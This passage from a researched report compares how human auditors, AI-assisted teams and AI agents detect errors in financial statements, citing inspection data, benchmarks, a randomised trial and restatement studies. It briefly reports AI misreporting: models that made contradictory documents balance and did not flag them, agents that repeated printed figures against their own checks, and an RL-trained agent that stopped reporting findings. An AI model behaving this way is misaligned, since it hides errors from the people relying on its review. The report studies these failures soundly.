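The rates don't describe a typical audit either, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. At KPMG, they chose 48 of the 64 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a team looking at particular topics chose the other four. All eight deficient audits were among the 48.

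Whether American audits have improved as much as the table suggests is in dispute. EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and people. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), calculates that the fall from 20% to 8% had a 1 in 14,000 chance of arising randomly, and that earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. It argues that the regulator may have become laxer after the SEC replaced most of its board and cut its budget. The four firms' reports are also dated over a span of nine weeks, which could mean that some firms got findings removed. The post admits that this is speculation, as the process is confidential. But the rate has swung before. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives 12% for the same four firms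 in 2020 and 26% in 2022, so one year's figure is weak evidence of auditors' skill.

The British regulator, the FRC, grades audits on a different scale. In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026), 79% of 116 inspected audits needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as a year earlier. That share was 83% at the six largest firms and 46% at the others, but inspectors looked at only 13 audits from the others. Three of the 116 audits needed significant improvements, down from ten. The most common problem was impairment, the question of whether an asset is still worth its recorded value. Inspectors found problems in 49% of the audits where they examined it, mostly because auditors had not properly evaluated or challenged the assumptions behind management's figures.

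High deficiency rates can coexist with accurate opinions. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the 46% deficiency rate with what it describes as extraordinarily high accuracy in audit opinions. Both are possible partly because most companies' statements may be materially correct before the auditor arrives. If 3 companies in 100 have a material misstatement and the auditors miss all three, 97% of their opinions are still right, even though their detection rate is zero. Opinion accuracy therefore can't serve as the human detection rate in a comparison with AI. Inspection results can't either, and they no longer describe purely human work. Deloitte, for example, calls its approach "human-led, AI-powered".

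### Why people miss errors

Sampling is the simplest reason human reviewers miss errors, and extra layers of review don't fix this because a manager who reviews a test of 60 invoices learns nothing directly about the invoices outside the sample.

Time pressure can discourage auditors from fixing errors, partly because stopping to fix one may put them over the time budget and lower their performance rating, as Gold and colleagues note from earlier research. In the British inspections, a common weakness was that senior reviewers and specialists got involved late, which limited how far they could challenge the work. Neither source measures how many errors remain as a result.

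Familiarity with a client can help auditors by showing them what usually goes wrong, but it can also lead them to assume that nothing has changed since last year. When British firms analysed why their audits had fallen short, common causes included relying too heavily on assumed knowledge and the previous year's work, and paying too little attention to areas that seemed routine. An auditor who found the lift company's monthly contracts in order last year might repeat the same test and not notice that the company now sells annual ones. Prior knowledge did help the specialists in Owhoso and colleagues' study, who did well because they knew the industry.

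Trust in the previous reviewer can remove much of the benefit of having several layers of review. Suppose, for illustration, that a senior finds half of the errors in a file. If a manager independently finds half of the rest, together they find 75%. If the manager skims because the senior has already signed, and finds only a fifth of the rest, the total is 60%. Reviewers do respond to who prepared the work. Gold and colleagues cite *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity* (Asare and McDaniel, 1996) for the finding that familiarity with the preparer affects detection. Preparers can also influence a reviewer by what they emphasise in the working paper. Reviewers may not realise how much they are missing. *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005) found them overconfident in their judgements about errors, with no difference between staff and senior auditors.

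People do better work when they know that somebody will review it, so a layer of review may prevent many errors even if it finds few. Seeded-error studies don't measure this benefit because the researchers plant the errors themselves.

Finally, an auditor can find an error and not report it. Gold and colleagues gave more than 190 auditors a scenario in which they discover, after the detailed review has finished, an error that points to a material misstatement. Auditors were more willing to report the error if their office treated mistakes as something to learn from than if it blamed people for them. In the office that blamed people, they were also less willing to report a colleague's error than their own. Both effects appeared for mechanical errors but not for conceptual ones. The experiment measured only what auditors said they would do. They might be more reluctant in a real office, where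 reporting the error would also embarrass the supervisor who had approved the file.

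## What AI finds and misses when it reviews statements alone

In experiments, people who review working papers rarely find more than half of the seeded errors. AI has no comparable typical figure, because "AI review" covers three very different kinds of software, and researchers have tested them on different errors. These tests mostly concern *a*, the term in the detection-rate formula for the share of errors that the AI flags.

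### How automated review works

In a rule check, an accountant decides what must be true of the records, a programmer codes this as a formula, and software applies the formula to every record and lists the failures. American listed companies, for example, file their statements in XBRL, a format that tags each number with its accounting concept, period and unit. The Data Quality Committee issues rules for these filings. Some compare a reported total with the sum of its parts, and others flag negative values where only positive ones make sense. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinAuditing*, collected 4,545 error messages from these rules for 372 companies between 2020 and 2024.

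A rule finds only the kind of error its author thought of, and only if the records contain the data it needs. For the lift company, a rule could compare the share of the contract period that has passed with the share of the price booked as revenue. It would catch the $90,000 overstatement if the ledger included the contract's start and end dates, but not if they appeared only in a scanned contract.

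Anomaly detection software learns which combinations of account, amount, date and other details are normal in a ledger, without needing such a rule. It converts each posting's details into numbers, scores the posting by how far it departs from the normal combinations, and ranks the postings so that an auditor can start with the most unusual. A nearest-neighbour detector scores a posting by its distance from the most similar ones. An autoencoder, a kind of neural network, learns to compress and rebuild postings, and gives high scores to those it rebuilds badly.

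But software that looks for unusual postings can flag correct ones and miss errors that look normal. If the lift company books every annual contract in full, the misstated postings resemble one another, so the software may not flag them. What it detects also depends on how it represents the data. In tests on client ledgers, Gronewald and colleagues found that giving each account its own column exposed postings to accounts the company had never used. When they instead represented each account by how often it appeared, the detectors largely missed postings in which the account on the other side of the entry was new.

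Detectors that score each posting separately have trouble with errors that lie in the relationship between entries. On a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, detectors trained without labelled examples almost never ranked such errors in their top 1,000. One type is the irregular matching of entries that settle one another. The detector with the most hits in its top 1,000 ranked the first error of this type 4,641st, and a model trained on labelled errors also had none in its top 1,000. Two simpler detectors had lower hit rates but found all eight types of error within their top 1,386 entries, so auditors may have to choose between finding more errors and finding more kinds of error.

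A language-model agent works more like a junior auditor. It receives an instruction and tools, such as file search and a calculator. The model chooses a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next. To check the lift company's revenue, an agent would open the invoice, search for the contract, read its dates and payment terms, and work out that $30,000 belongs in this year. It would then compare that figure with the ledger and flag the difference. Nobody has to write a rule about lift contracts in advance, but the agent can open the wrong contract, misread a date, or never reach that invoice.

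### The case for testing every entry

The strongest argument for automation is that a mediocre check of everything can find far more errors than a careful check of a small sample. In the invented ledger of 10,000 entries, an auditor who detects 60% of the errors in the entries they test, and tests 200 at random, finds on average 1.2 of the 100 errors. Software that detects only 30% finds 30 if it tests every entry.

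A rule check also applies the same test to the ten-thousandth entry as to the first, and running it again next month costs almost nothing. Tight time budgets and a colleague's signature can make human reviewers look less carefully, but they don't affect a rule check. Because the check is so consistent, however, a firm that uses the same rules for 500 clients will miss the same kind of error at all 500.

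AI agents also work faster than auditors. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on the kind of statement-audit work that firms give to junior staff. They invented six companies in manufacturing and staffing services, with an average of 179 files each, and had the models use the files to fill in audit workpapers. A run took 7 to 12 minutes, compared with an estimated 2 to 12 hours for an auditor. Most of the paper's authors work or have worked at Modus, an audit software company, but licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the reference answers.

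The models were much less consistent than a rule check. A workpaper passed only if it met every criterion, and there were about ten criteria on average. The best model passed 69.17% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 44.44% on all eight attempts. If it had a 69% chance on every task, it would pass only about 5% of them eight times in a row. So the model is dependable on some workpapers and unreliable on others, and a firm that wants to use it unsupervised needs to know which ones it handles dependably. A workpaper that passes may also contain errors outside the points that the auditors chose to score.

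An agent given the whole ledger may not read all of it. *Priced, not passed* (2026) tested agents on records in the format of SPED, Brazil's digital bookkeeping system, with 15 kinds of defect. It measured the cost of missed defects by the legal fines for them. Agents working alone did worse than a fixed set of rules, even when they could run checks during the task. This was partly because they didn't keep paging through the records, so they missed defects that the rules would have caught.

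The agents appeared to find 57.8% of the defects that the rules could not detect, but the study now treats this figure as exploratory because a leak contaminated the test. In a later version, the software had to run the rules first, and the agent then worked with the results. This combination beat the original rules under most of the enforcement conditions tested, even with poor scans. It is the most sensible design in this literature, since the rules provide full coverage and the agent can focus on what they miss. But an agent may still add nothing. When the team trained a model for the job with reinforcement learning, the model ended up reporting no findings of its own.

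### From noticing an error to correcting it

An AI system can notice that a statement is wrong without knowing which figure is wrong, why, or what it should be. An early experiment measured these abilities separately. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, took 371 financial statements from large listed companies and had GPT-4 write transactions that would add up to the figures. They then had GPT-4 insert errors: a missing row, a wrong number, a redundant row, or an item in the wrong category. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to check the statements against the transactions. These are the results from samples of 150 statements:

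| Stage | GPT-3.5, one error | GPT-4, one error | GPT-4, several errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed that the statement was wrong | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Named the type of error | 76.4% | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| Located the entry | 41.8% | 73.7% | 58.7% |
| Ranked the right accounting standard first | 13.7% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Completed the whole audit task | 2.5% | 4.1% | 3.0% |

The lift company example helps explain why the scores fall so steeply. Its balance sheet might list cash of $200,000 and unpaid invoices of $120,000, but total current assets of $350,000. A reviewer can tell that something is wrong by adding the two items. But either item or the total could be wrong, or the company could have left out a row worth $30,000. To locate the error, the reviewer has to trace each figure back to the ledger. To explain it, they have to know which accounting rule applies. To correct it, they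 have to work out the right amount and change every figure that depends on it.

Failures at these stages compound. GPT-4's scores for identifying the type of error, the entry and the standard multiply to about 17%, before it has corrected anything. The model's corrected table also had to match the reference almost word for word, so the 4.1% score for the whole task probably excludes some corrections that an accountant would have accepted.

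The models' perfect scores for noticing errors are weak evidence of how they would perform in real audits. Neither model missed an error or raised a false alarm, and since even GPT-3.5 made no mistakes, the test was probably too easy. The transactions were few and tidy, and GPT-4 wrote both the transactions and the errors. Even without these problems, 150 cases without a miss would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 2%. Both models are also long out of date.

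Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *FinRule-Bench*, for which they planted rule violations in statements from companies' 2024 annual reports. When several violations could be present, GPT-4o correctly judged whether there were any in up to 80.1% of cases, but identified the exact set of broken rules in at most 34.2%. The most common failure was finding some violations and missing or misplacing others.

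Models from 2025 and 2026 had a narrower gap between noticing an error and identifying it, though on a simpler bookkeeping task. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses. Some bundles contained a planted contradiction, such as an invoice total that didn't match its lines. In 1,380 attempts on these bundles, the models noticed a contradiction in 1,110 and chose the right type from a list of 23 in 994, or about 90% of the cases they noticed.

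The recent result closest to an audit firm's own review comes from Huang and colleagues, who also had models review 45 workpapers. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the number that met every criterion from 13 (28.89%) to 28 (62.22%). This required the model to locate and correct errors as well as notice them, which GPT-4 could rarely do in the earlier experiment. But 17 workpapers still failed after the review. The improvement is also a net figure, so it doesn't show whether the review made any sound workpapers wrong.

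These differences matter in AI-led review because a person still has to search the balance sheet if the AI reports only that it contains an error. If the AI flags the wrong row, a reviewer who finds that row correct may dismiss the warning and miss the error the AI had detected.

Asking a model to correct the books can also make it worse at reporting errors. In one experiment, Tumpati and colleagues compared each model's balance sheet with the one its own ledger entries implied, told the model the differences, and let it revise once. This raised the share of exactly correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for three models. But the share of planted contradictions identified correctly fell by 52 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 17 for Qwen 3 235B, and 13 for Gemini 3 Flash, though Gemini's drop was not statistically significant. The feedback seems to have encouraged the models to make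 contradictory documents agree instead of flagging the contradictions. A company that tells its bookkeeping software to make everything balance may run into the same problem.

### Arithmetic, reading and accounting rules

Mechanical errors are the easiest kind for rule checks to find, but language models have had more trouble with them. In *FinAuditing*, Wang and colleagues tested whether 13 language models could find errors that the Data Quality Committee's rules had already found in real filings. When the models had to list the wrongly tagged items, the best one named at least one of them in only 12.42% of cases. When they had to find a reported figure and calculate what it should have been, the best got both right in 13.86% of cases. They did better when told where to look. Given two items with a faulty relationship, GPT-4o chose the right type of fault from three options 91.8% of the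 time.

Simple code had found all of these errors, so the results are a reason not to use a language model for a job that a formula can do. They are weak evidence of what current AI can do, because the models were old, had no tools, and each had to read about 34,000 tokens (word fragments) of filing data on average.

Agents with tools have since done much better on the calculation task. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of model and agent software on 67 cases from 50 real filings. In each case, the agent had to find a reported figure and recalculate it from the related figures. The best combination got both numbers right in 54.73% of attempts. The cases differ from those in *FinAuditing*, so comparing the two scores gives only a rough measure of progress.

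With the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy ranged from 15.92% to 46.77% depending on the agent software around it. With one of the simpler programs, 59.2% of the model's answers failed because they were not in a valid format. A firm therefore can't use a model's published score to infer how well its own system, built on that model, will detect errors.

Both studies drew their cases from filings that had triggered error messages, so neither shows how often the systems would flag error-free filings.

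The latest models rarely misread ordinary statement figures. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked three agents 540 questions about company filings and checked the numbers in their answers. The questions tested financial analysis rather than error detection, but a reviewer has to read figures correctly before comparing them. For questions about financial statements, 98.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers and 99.6% of GPT-6 Astra's matched the source or followed correctly from it. Nearly as many also referred to the right thing.

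The remaining mistakes are often hard to spot because the number appears in the filing. For example, when asked for Exxon Mobil's current debt, Claude gave 4,892, which was only the long-term debt due within a year, instead of 4,955. Such mistakes were much more common for the combined shareholdings of groups of investment managers, where fewer than half of each agent's numbers referred to the right thing. GPT-6 Astra reported that one group held 256 shares in a company, when the group held 2,854,645 and 256 was the holding of a single member.

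An agent that makes this kind of mistake during a review could compare the ledger with the wrong line and either raise a false alarm or miss a real error. XBRL tags might help, because they record what each number refers to. The agents in this study read plain text without the tags, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether adding them would reduce mistakes. They did find bugs in the scoring program. Fixing these raised the share of Claude's numbers scored as referring to the right thing from 70.8% to 93.8%, with no change in Claude's answers. Small differences between published scores therefore deserve little weight.

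Scanned documents remain much harder. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) had agents search an archive of scanned Treasury records for a single figure. The two best, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded in 64.8% and 60.0% of attempts. Most failures were wrong numbers, often off by one digit. The agents also tended to report the printed figure even when their own check contradicted it, which is more worrying in a reviewer because an auditor would want to know about the contradiction.

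Some accounting rules are much harder for a language model to check than others. In the *FinRule-Bench* tests, when a statement broke exactly one rule and the model had no worked examples, it identified the broken rule 92.2% of the time if the rule was arithmetical and 15.9% of the time if the rule connected several records. Malarkkan and colleagues had written code for all 16 rules to establish the right answers, so code can check even the rules that were hard for a language model. In practice, though, somebody must first identify the rule and put the necessary data into a form that code can use.

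Conceptual errors often depend on contracts and other documents for which nobody has done that work, and language models can help most with these errors. In the *FinBalance* bookkeeping test, the models did best on contradictions involving bank balances, leases and simple transfers. They did worst on certain taxes and on whether a company had earned its revenue yet, which is the kind of error the lift company made.

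### Misleading statements and fraud

Fraud is harder still to detect, because someone has tried to make the figures and explanations look right. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on SEC enforcement actions involving 84 companies. In one test, models classified passages from the companies' original reports as misleading or not. GPT-5.5 identified 12 of the 294 misleading passages (4.1%), and the best model, a version of Qwen, identified 24.5%.

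All 294 passages were misleading, so the test can't measure false alarms, and a program that always answered "misleading" would have scored 100%. The model saw each passage alone, without the corrected figures or the company's records. In its 2002 report, for example, the newspaper and broadcasting company Tribune attributed a 2% rise in revenue to improvements in its publishing, broadcasting and interactive businesses. Two of its newspapers had been inflating their paid circulation, but no reader could have learned that from the passage. The 4.1% is therefore a poor estimate of how much fraud an AI would find in an audit, where it could examine invoices, contracts and bank records.

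According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 mostly looked for false statements and did not consider what a passage had left out. In one passage, MQ Associates acknowledged that its centres had grown more slowly than its market, and the model treated this admission as a sign of honesty. The company later restated a $1.2 million profit as a $3.7 million loss. Litvak's AI reviewers of psychology papers had similar trouble with omissions.

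Some correct answers were partly luck. GPT-5.5 labelled a passage from Premier Financial Bancorp as misleading because it listed $332 million in loans but only $62 million in total assets, which is impossible. The actual misconduct involved fictitious loans and concealed losses. If the asset figure had been plausible, the model might well have accepted the passage.

In another test, GPT-5.5 received the original figures, the corrected figures and management's explanation of the company's performance. It rejected the explanation in all 34 cases, but every explanation was wrong, and the corrections already showed that something had been wrong with the original figures. The model also struggled to say what had happened. In the MQ Associates case, it pointed out that management's explanation covered the wrong years, but it did not identify the real cause, an allowance against unpaid bills that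 was too small.

Finally, the models read descriptions of the misconduct and sorted them into five types, such as booking revenue too early or delaying expenses. GPT-5.5 classified 52.2% of cases correctly, compared with about 37% for always choosing the most common type. Investigators had already uncovered the fraud in every case, so this score measures how well a model classifies known fraud, not whether it can find fraud.

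## Studies that compare human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led work

A search found no study comparing how many errors fully automated and collaborative reviews of accounts detect. He, Gu and colleagues tested language models on errors in financial documents in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, but this kind of benchmark has no human reviewers for comparison. The closest evidence comes from accountants who use AI for bookkeeping, a randomised trial in social science, and audit firms that hired AI specialists. Only the trial counted the errors people found under different arrangements.

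### Accountants who use AI for bookkeeping

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied how generative AI affects accountants' daily work. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, they surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of entries from 79 small and midsize firms, using data from a company that sells AI-based accounting software. The software sorts transactions into accounts, summarises contracts and looks for anomalies. Accountants can accept or override its suggestions, so the study covers AI-assisted work, though in bookkeeping rather than audit.

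The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025. About 10% of the accountants used AI in their daily routines, and another 10% had never tried it. The blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) points out that almost all of them already used the company's software, so they were not a cross-section of the profession.

The accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. Extensive users of AI spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week, and more on talking to clients and on quality assurance. Their ledgers were 12% more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts in use. They also closed each month's books 7.5 days sooner. The average close took about three weeks, so AI users needed roughly a third less time, according to the blog post.

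Neither of the last two results measures the share of errors found, though Choi and Xie treat both as improvements in reporting quality. Suppose the lift company's software posts the $120,000 invoice to a new account called "annual maintenance contracts" instead of to general revenue. The ledger is more detailed, but revenue is still overstated by $90,000. A faster close might mean that staff match transactions more quickly, or that they check less. Managers get the figures a week earlier and may spot a mistake sooner, but staff have a week less to find it before the books close.

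The 79 firms also chose whether to use AI. A firm with tidy records and capable staff may be more likely to adopt new software and may also close its books faster, with or without AI. Choi and Xie (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Human + AI in Accounting*, their entry in a registry of randomised trials, and give it as a reason for running an experiment.

In a pilot of that experiment, they gave AI assistance to randomly chosen participants, who put transactions in the right accounts more often than the others and finished sooner. Random assignment makes this better evidence about the effect of AI than the field data. But the analysis is preliminary, and the pilot measured how accurately people categorised transactions, not how many errors they found in someone else's work.

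The software in the study also gives each suggestion a confidence score, and a low score works much like a flag. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers as finding that accountants "tend to still follow AI's suggestions" on uncertain transactions. This means a low *c* in the detection formula, because people let through possible errors that the system has flagged.

Experience may help. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that senior accountants step in when the system's confidence drops, while junior staff are more likely to accept its output. The researchers, as quoted by CFO Dive, say more cautiously that less experienced accountants "may" rely on the AI when its confidence is low, or may use it too little. More experienced accountants also used AI more for sorting transactions and slightly less for accruals, the entries that put revenue and costs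 in the right period. Using it less for accruals seems sensible, since the lift company's mistake involved them.

A larger trial could settle some of this, but it has not reported results. The first registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (2024), described the whole project as a randomised controlled trial. The April 2025 version relies on field data from the software company and adds an experiment. It plans for 50 accountants who use AI, 50 who don't, and 200 who answer surveys, so the randomised comparison would involve about 100 people. The trial was due to end in June 2025, but the registry still listed it as incomplete in May 2026. Its main outcomes include timeliness and the quality of accruals but no count of errors found, so even the finished trial may provide little evidence about error detection.

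### A three-way trial from social science

The closest evidence on this question comes from researchers checking each other's published work. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams of about three at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. Each team received a published article in economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code.

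Teams had seven hours. They first reran the code to check whether a few selected results matched the published ones, then looked for coding errors and proposed further tests of the article's conclusions. Every event included two articles with undisclosed errors that the organisers already knew about.

Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to work entirely through ChatGPT. They uploaded the files, asked it what to do, and ran only code it had written. They were not supposed to read the article, data or code themselves, though the organisers relied on their honesty.

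| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The reproduction rate is the less relevant figure here, although it has attracted the most attention. Reproducing a result means running the authors' code and getting the same number. Rerunning the lift company's revenue spreadsheet would produce the same incorrect $120,000.

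The error counts are closer to a detection rate. A major error was one that could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in building a key variable, so the distinction between major and minor errors loosely resembles materiality. Human-only teams found 56 major errors in total, assisted teams 26 and AI-led teams 8. These totals count an error once for each team that found it, so at least 27 of the 35 AI-led teams found no major errors. The difference in major errors between human-only and assisted teams was statistically significant, but none of the differences in minor errors was.

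Brodeur and colleagues also measured the share of known errors that each team missed, and the advantage of working without AI looks smaller on this measure. Teams missed 85% of known errors on average. AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than human-only teams. Assisted teams missed only 4 points more, which could easily be due to chance. These figures imply detection rates of very roughly 22% for human-only teams, 18% for assisted teams and 7% for AI-led teams. The advantage may be smaller partly because this measure includes minor errors, and assisted teams found slightly more of those.

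Even the human-only rate is far below that of reviewers of audit working papers, who find nearly half of seeded errors in experiments. The tasks differ too much to compare the skill of auditors and social scientists, but the human-only rate does show that a capable team can miss many errors in a day.

False reports averaged about 0.7 per team and did not differ significantly between the arrangements, so there was no sign that reporting false errors kept AI-led teams from finding real ones. But AI-led teams found so few real errors that false ones may have made up about half of their reports.

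The trial also shows that time to detection can mislead when it is measured only among teams that found an error. Among teams that found a major error, human-only teams took an average of 111 minutes to find their first, assisted teams 130 and AI-led teams 153, but these differences could be due to chance. When the analysis also includes teams that never found a major error, AI-led teams are significantly slower than human-only teams.

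### Why the AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors

The trial offers limited support for the idea that assisted teams trusted ChatGPT too much, although experiments in other settings do find this, as the next section explains. Assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found fewer errors, but the difference was not statistically significant. Teams with more experience of AI seemed to find errors faster, again without clear significance. Neither pattern would be expected if using the tool was itself the problem, but the teams chose how much to use it, so neither comparison is conclusive.

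The human-only teams' advantage may be partly due to ChatGPT being poorly suited to the statistics programs used. The researchers worked in either Stata or R, and human-only teams using Stata found significantly more major errors than every other group. ChatGPT could run Python code itself but had no built-in support for Stata or R.

Differences in effort may also explain part of the findings. Participants became co-authors however well they did, and nobody was paid for finding errors. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that good coders in human-only teams may have tried harder because their team's result reflected on them, while people with ChatGPT may have left some of the responsibility to it. If so, the findings partly reflect effort rather than the technology itself, but an audit firm would have the same problem if its staff reacted the same way.

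The AI-led result also calls for caution, because the trial's rules were stricter than those in most AI-led review of accounts. A reviewer who receives a flagged invoice can normally open it and read the contract, but the AI-led teams had to rely on ChatGPT for this kind of checking. Some of them failed to reproduce the results, and those that succeeded took twice as long as the other teams, which left less of the day for finding errors. In focus groups the following spring, participants described invented file paths, long debugging loops and growing fatigue with writing prompts. They already knew the trial's results, which may have affected what they remembered.

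### Newer models

The trial tested chatbots from 2024, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and AI has improved a great deal since. A search found no study that repeated the three-way comparison with newer models, but a later study tested AI agents on reproducing results, the first of the three tasks.

Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two coding agents 221 tasks from 54 articles to complete without human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of the articles. The figures for Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%. Much of the difference came from untidy code, such as file paths that worked only on the original researchers' computers. Claude Code repaired such problems every time, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

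These scores are not directly comparable with the 37% in the trial, because the articles were different and, apart from ten tasks with missing data or code, the researchers kept only results that were identical in three manual runs. Still, the AI-led teams' low reproduction rate clearly no longer describes what AI can do. Their error counts may also be out of date, but this study tested only whether AI can rerun code, which is a different ability from noticing that the code is wrong.

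Ten of the study's tasks had missing data or code, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. Both agents gave that answer every time when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published article, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the printed number. This is a concern for anyone who plans to give an AI reviewer a company's draft statements. Ten tasks is a small sample, but it would be a simple precaution to have an AI system calculate a figure from the ledger before it sees what the company reported.

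### Audit firms that hired AI specialists

The evidence from real audits of financial statements is indirect. Audit firms rarely publish which audits used AI, so researchers have inferred AI use from whom the firms employ and then compared it with how often the firms' clients later had to restate their accounts.

In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 employee profiles from 36 large American audit firms. They identified AI workers from job descriptions, patents, publications and awards. They then estimated how the rise in a firm's share of AI workers over the three years before an audit related to the chance of a restatement, adjusting for the client's size, industry, finances and other features.

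About 14% of the financial statements in the paper's data led to a restatement. A one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI staff was associated with a rate 5 percentage points lower, which implies a fall from 14% to about 9%. The paper calls this a 5.0% reduction, which could be misread as a fall to 13.3%. The rate of material restatements was 1.4 points lower, from a base of about 3%.

These effects are large for a small change in staffing. One standard deviation in the share of AI staff was 0.07% of the workforce, or about 30 people at a firm the size of EY. A small central team could have effects this large by building tools that thousands of auditors use, and partners told Fedyk and colleagues that their firms worked this way. The link remained when the researchers allowed for growth in general software and data skills, and it was stronger for retailers, where partners expected AI to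 help most. But the analysis did not fully separate the effect of AI from lasting differences between audit firms. A firm that hires more AI specialists may also train its auditors better or turn away riskier clients.

Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, studied 648 local audit offices between 2011 and 2019. They compared each office before and after it first hired an AI specialist, using offices that had not yet hired one as a benchmark. This controls for lasting differences between offices, though an office may have changed in other ways when it hired its first specialist.

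They found no significant change in restatements overall. The most serious kind, in which a company announces that investors should no longer rely on its earlier statements, fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.4%, or about 35%. That estimate was significant only at the 10% level. Less serious restatements rose by 1.9 points, though this could be chance. If the rise is real, auditors may have prevented the worst errors but missed smaller ones, or companies may have become more willing to class an error as minor.

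In this study, restatements involving the SEC fell by an estimated 1.0 percentage point, more than their average rate of 0.8%. This suggests that the estimate is very imprecise, so its size is not very reliable.

Law and Shen also looked at going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive the next year. Errors fell by about a third after an office hired AI staff. Almost all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, which are warnings about companies that then survived. The auditors were no better at warning about companies that did go bankrupt.

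The two studies disagree on several points. Fedyk and colleagues found no link between AI and going-concern errors, and their restatement results became much weaker when they measured AI hiring by office, as Law and Shen did. In both studies, partners said that firms develop AI tools centrally, but those interviewed by Law and Shen added that local offices often decide whether to use them. The most consistent result is a fall of just over one percentage point in serious restatements.

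Neither study shows how the auditors used AI. It might have helped people choose what to test, or done most of the testing itself. Law and Shen estimate that offices that hired AI employees had 4.3% more auditors than they otherwise would have, so some of the improvement may have come from extra people. Nearly all of this work predates language models such as ChatGPT. The partners Fedyk and colleagues interviewed mostly described software that detected anomalies, matched orders to invoices, and read contracts and leases.

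### Fewer errors or fewer discoveries

The share of statements that companies later restate is the product of three factors:

restatement rate = m × (1 − d) × r

Here m is the share of draft statements with a serious misstatement, d is the share of these that the audit catches, and r is the share of those it misses that somebody later discovers and corrects. Studies of restatements measure only the product, m(1 − d)r.

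Suppose that 30 of an audit firm's 100 clients have a serious misstatement in their draft accounts. The auditors catch 15, the other 15 companies publish wrong figures, and 9 of them later restate their accounts. The firm then introduces AI, and restatements fall to 6. Perhaps the auditors now catch 20 misstatements, and people later discover 60% of the remaining 10, as before. Or perhaps the auditors still catch 15, but people now discover only 40% of the rest. Both cases produce 6 restatements, but 4 companies have undiscovered errors in the first case and 9 in the second.

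AI could make errors missed in one audit less likely to be found later. The same audit firm usually returns the next year, and a new team member might ask about a contract that last year's team accepted, whereas software with unchanged rules would accept it again. But a better tool may also uncover mistakes from earlier years, so that restatements rise as auditing improves. Restatement studies could therefore make AI look either better or worse than it is.

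Fedyk and colleagues counted restatements through 2019 for accounts up to 2017, to leave time for errors to surface. The apparent benefit of AI was larger for 2014–2017 than for 2010–2013. They reasonably attribute this to growing use of AI, but there was also less time to find errors in the later accounts. If errors took longer to surface in AI-heavy audits than in others, the study would have counted some misstated accounts as correct.

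Both studies found fewer restatements involving the SEC where auditors had invested in AI. These restatements depend less on the auditor noticing its own mistake, so the finding makes it somewhat more likely that serious errors actually became rarer. However, the estimates are weak, and the regulator can find only a fraction of what auditors miss.

| Study | Setting | Arrangement | Main outcome | What it can show |
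|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and Xie, field data | Bookkeeping, 79 firms | AI-assisted against little or no AI, by the firms' own choice | Books closed 7.5 days sooner; ledgers 12% more detailed | How work differs where accountants use AI, but not how many errors they find |
| Choi and Xie, pilot | Bookkeeping tasks | AI-assisted against human-only, assigned at random | More accurate and faster categorising | Whether AI helps people avoid one kind of error |
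| Brodeur and colleagues | Published social science | Human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led, assigned at random | 1.70, 0.74 and 0.23 major errors found per team | The effect of each arrangement with 2024 chatbots, outside accounting |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Published social science | AI agents working alone | 78.0% and 35.8% of articles fully reproduced | How well newer agents rerun an analysis, but not whether they notice errors in it |
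| Fedyk and colleagues | Statement audit, 36 firms | More against less hiring of AI staff; use in each audit unknown | Restatements 5 percentage points lower | A link between AI investment and errors that surface later |
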